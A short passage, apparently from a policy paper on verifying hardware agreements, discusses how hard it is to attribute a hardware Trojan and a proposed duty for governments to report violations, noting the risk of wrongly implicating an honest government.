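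Confirming that a device contains a Trojan does not establish who put it there. A third state may have intercepted the shipment, or a supplier may have deceived both sides. Baker and colleagues propose a reporting duty to help distinguish a company's violation from its government's. A government well placed to notice a violation first would have to report it, and silence would count as a sign that it was involved. The same duty could cover tampered devices, but it could wrongly implicate an honest government that missed the Trojan, which could easily happen with a change as small as an altered dopant.
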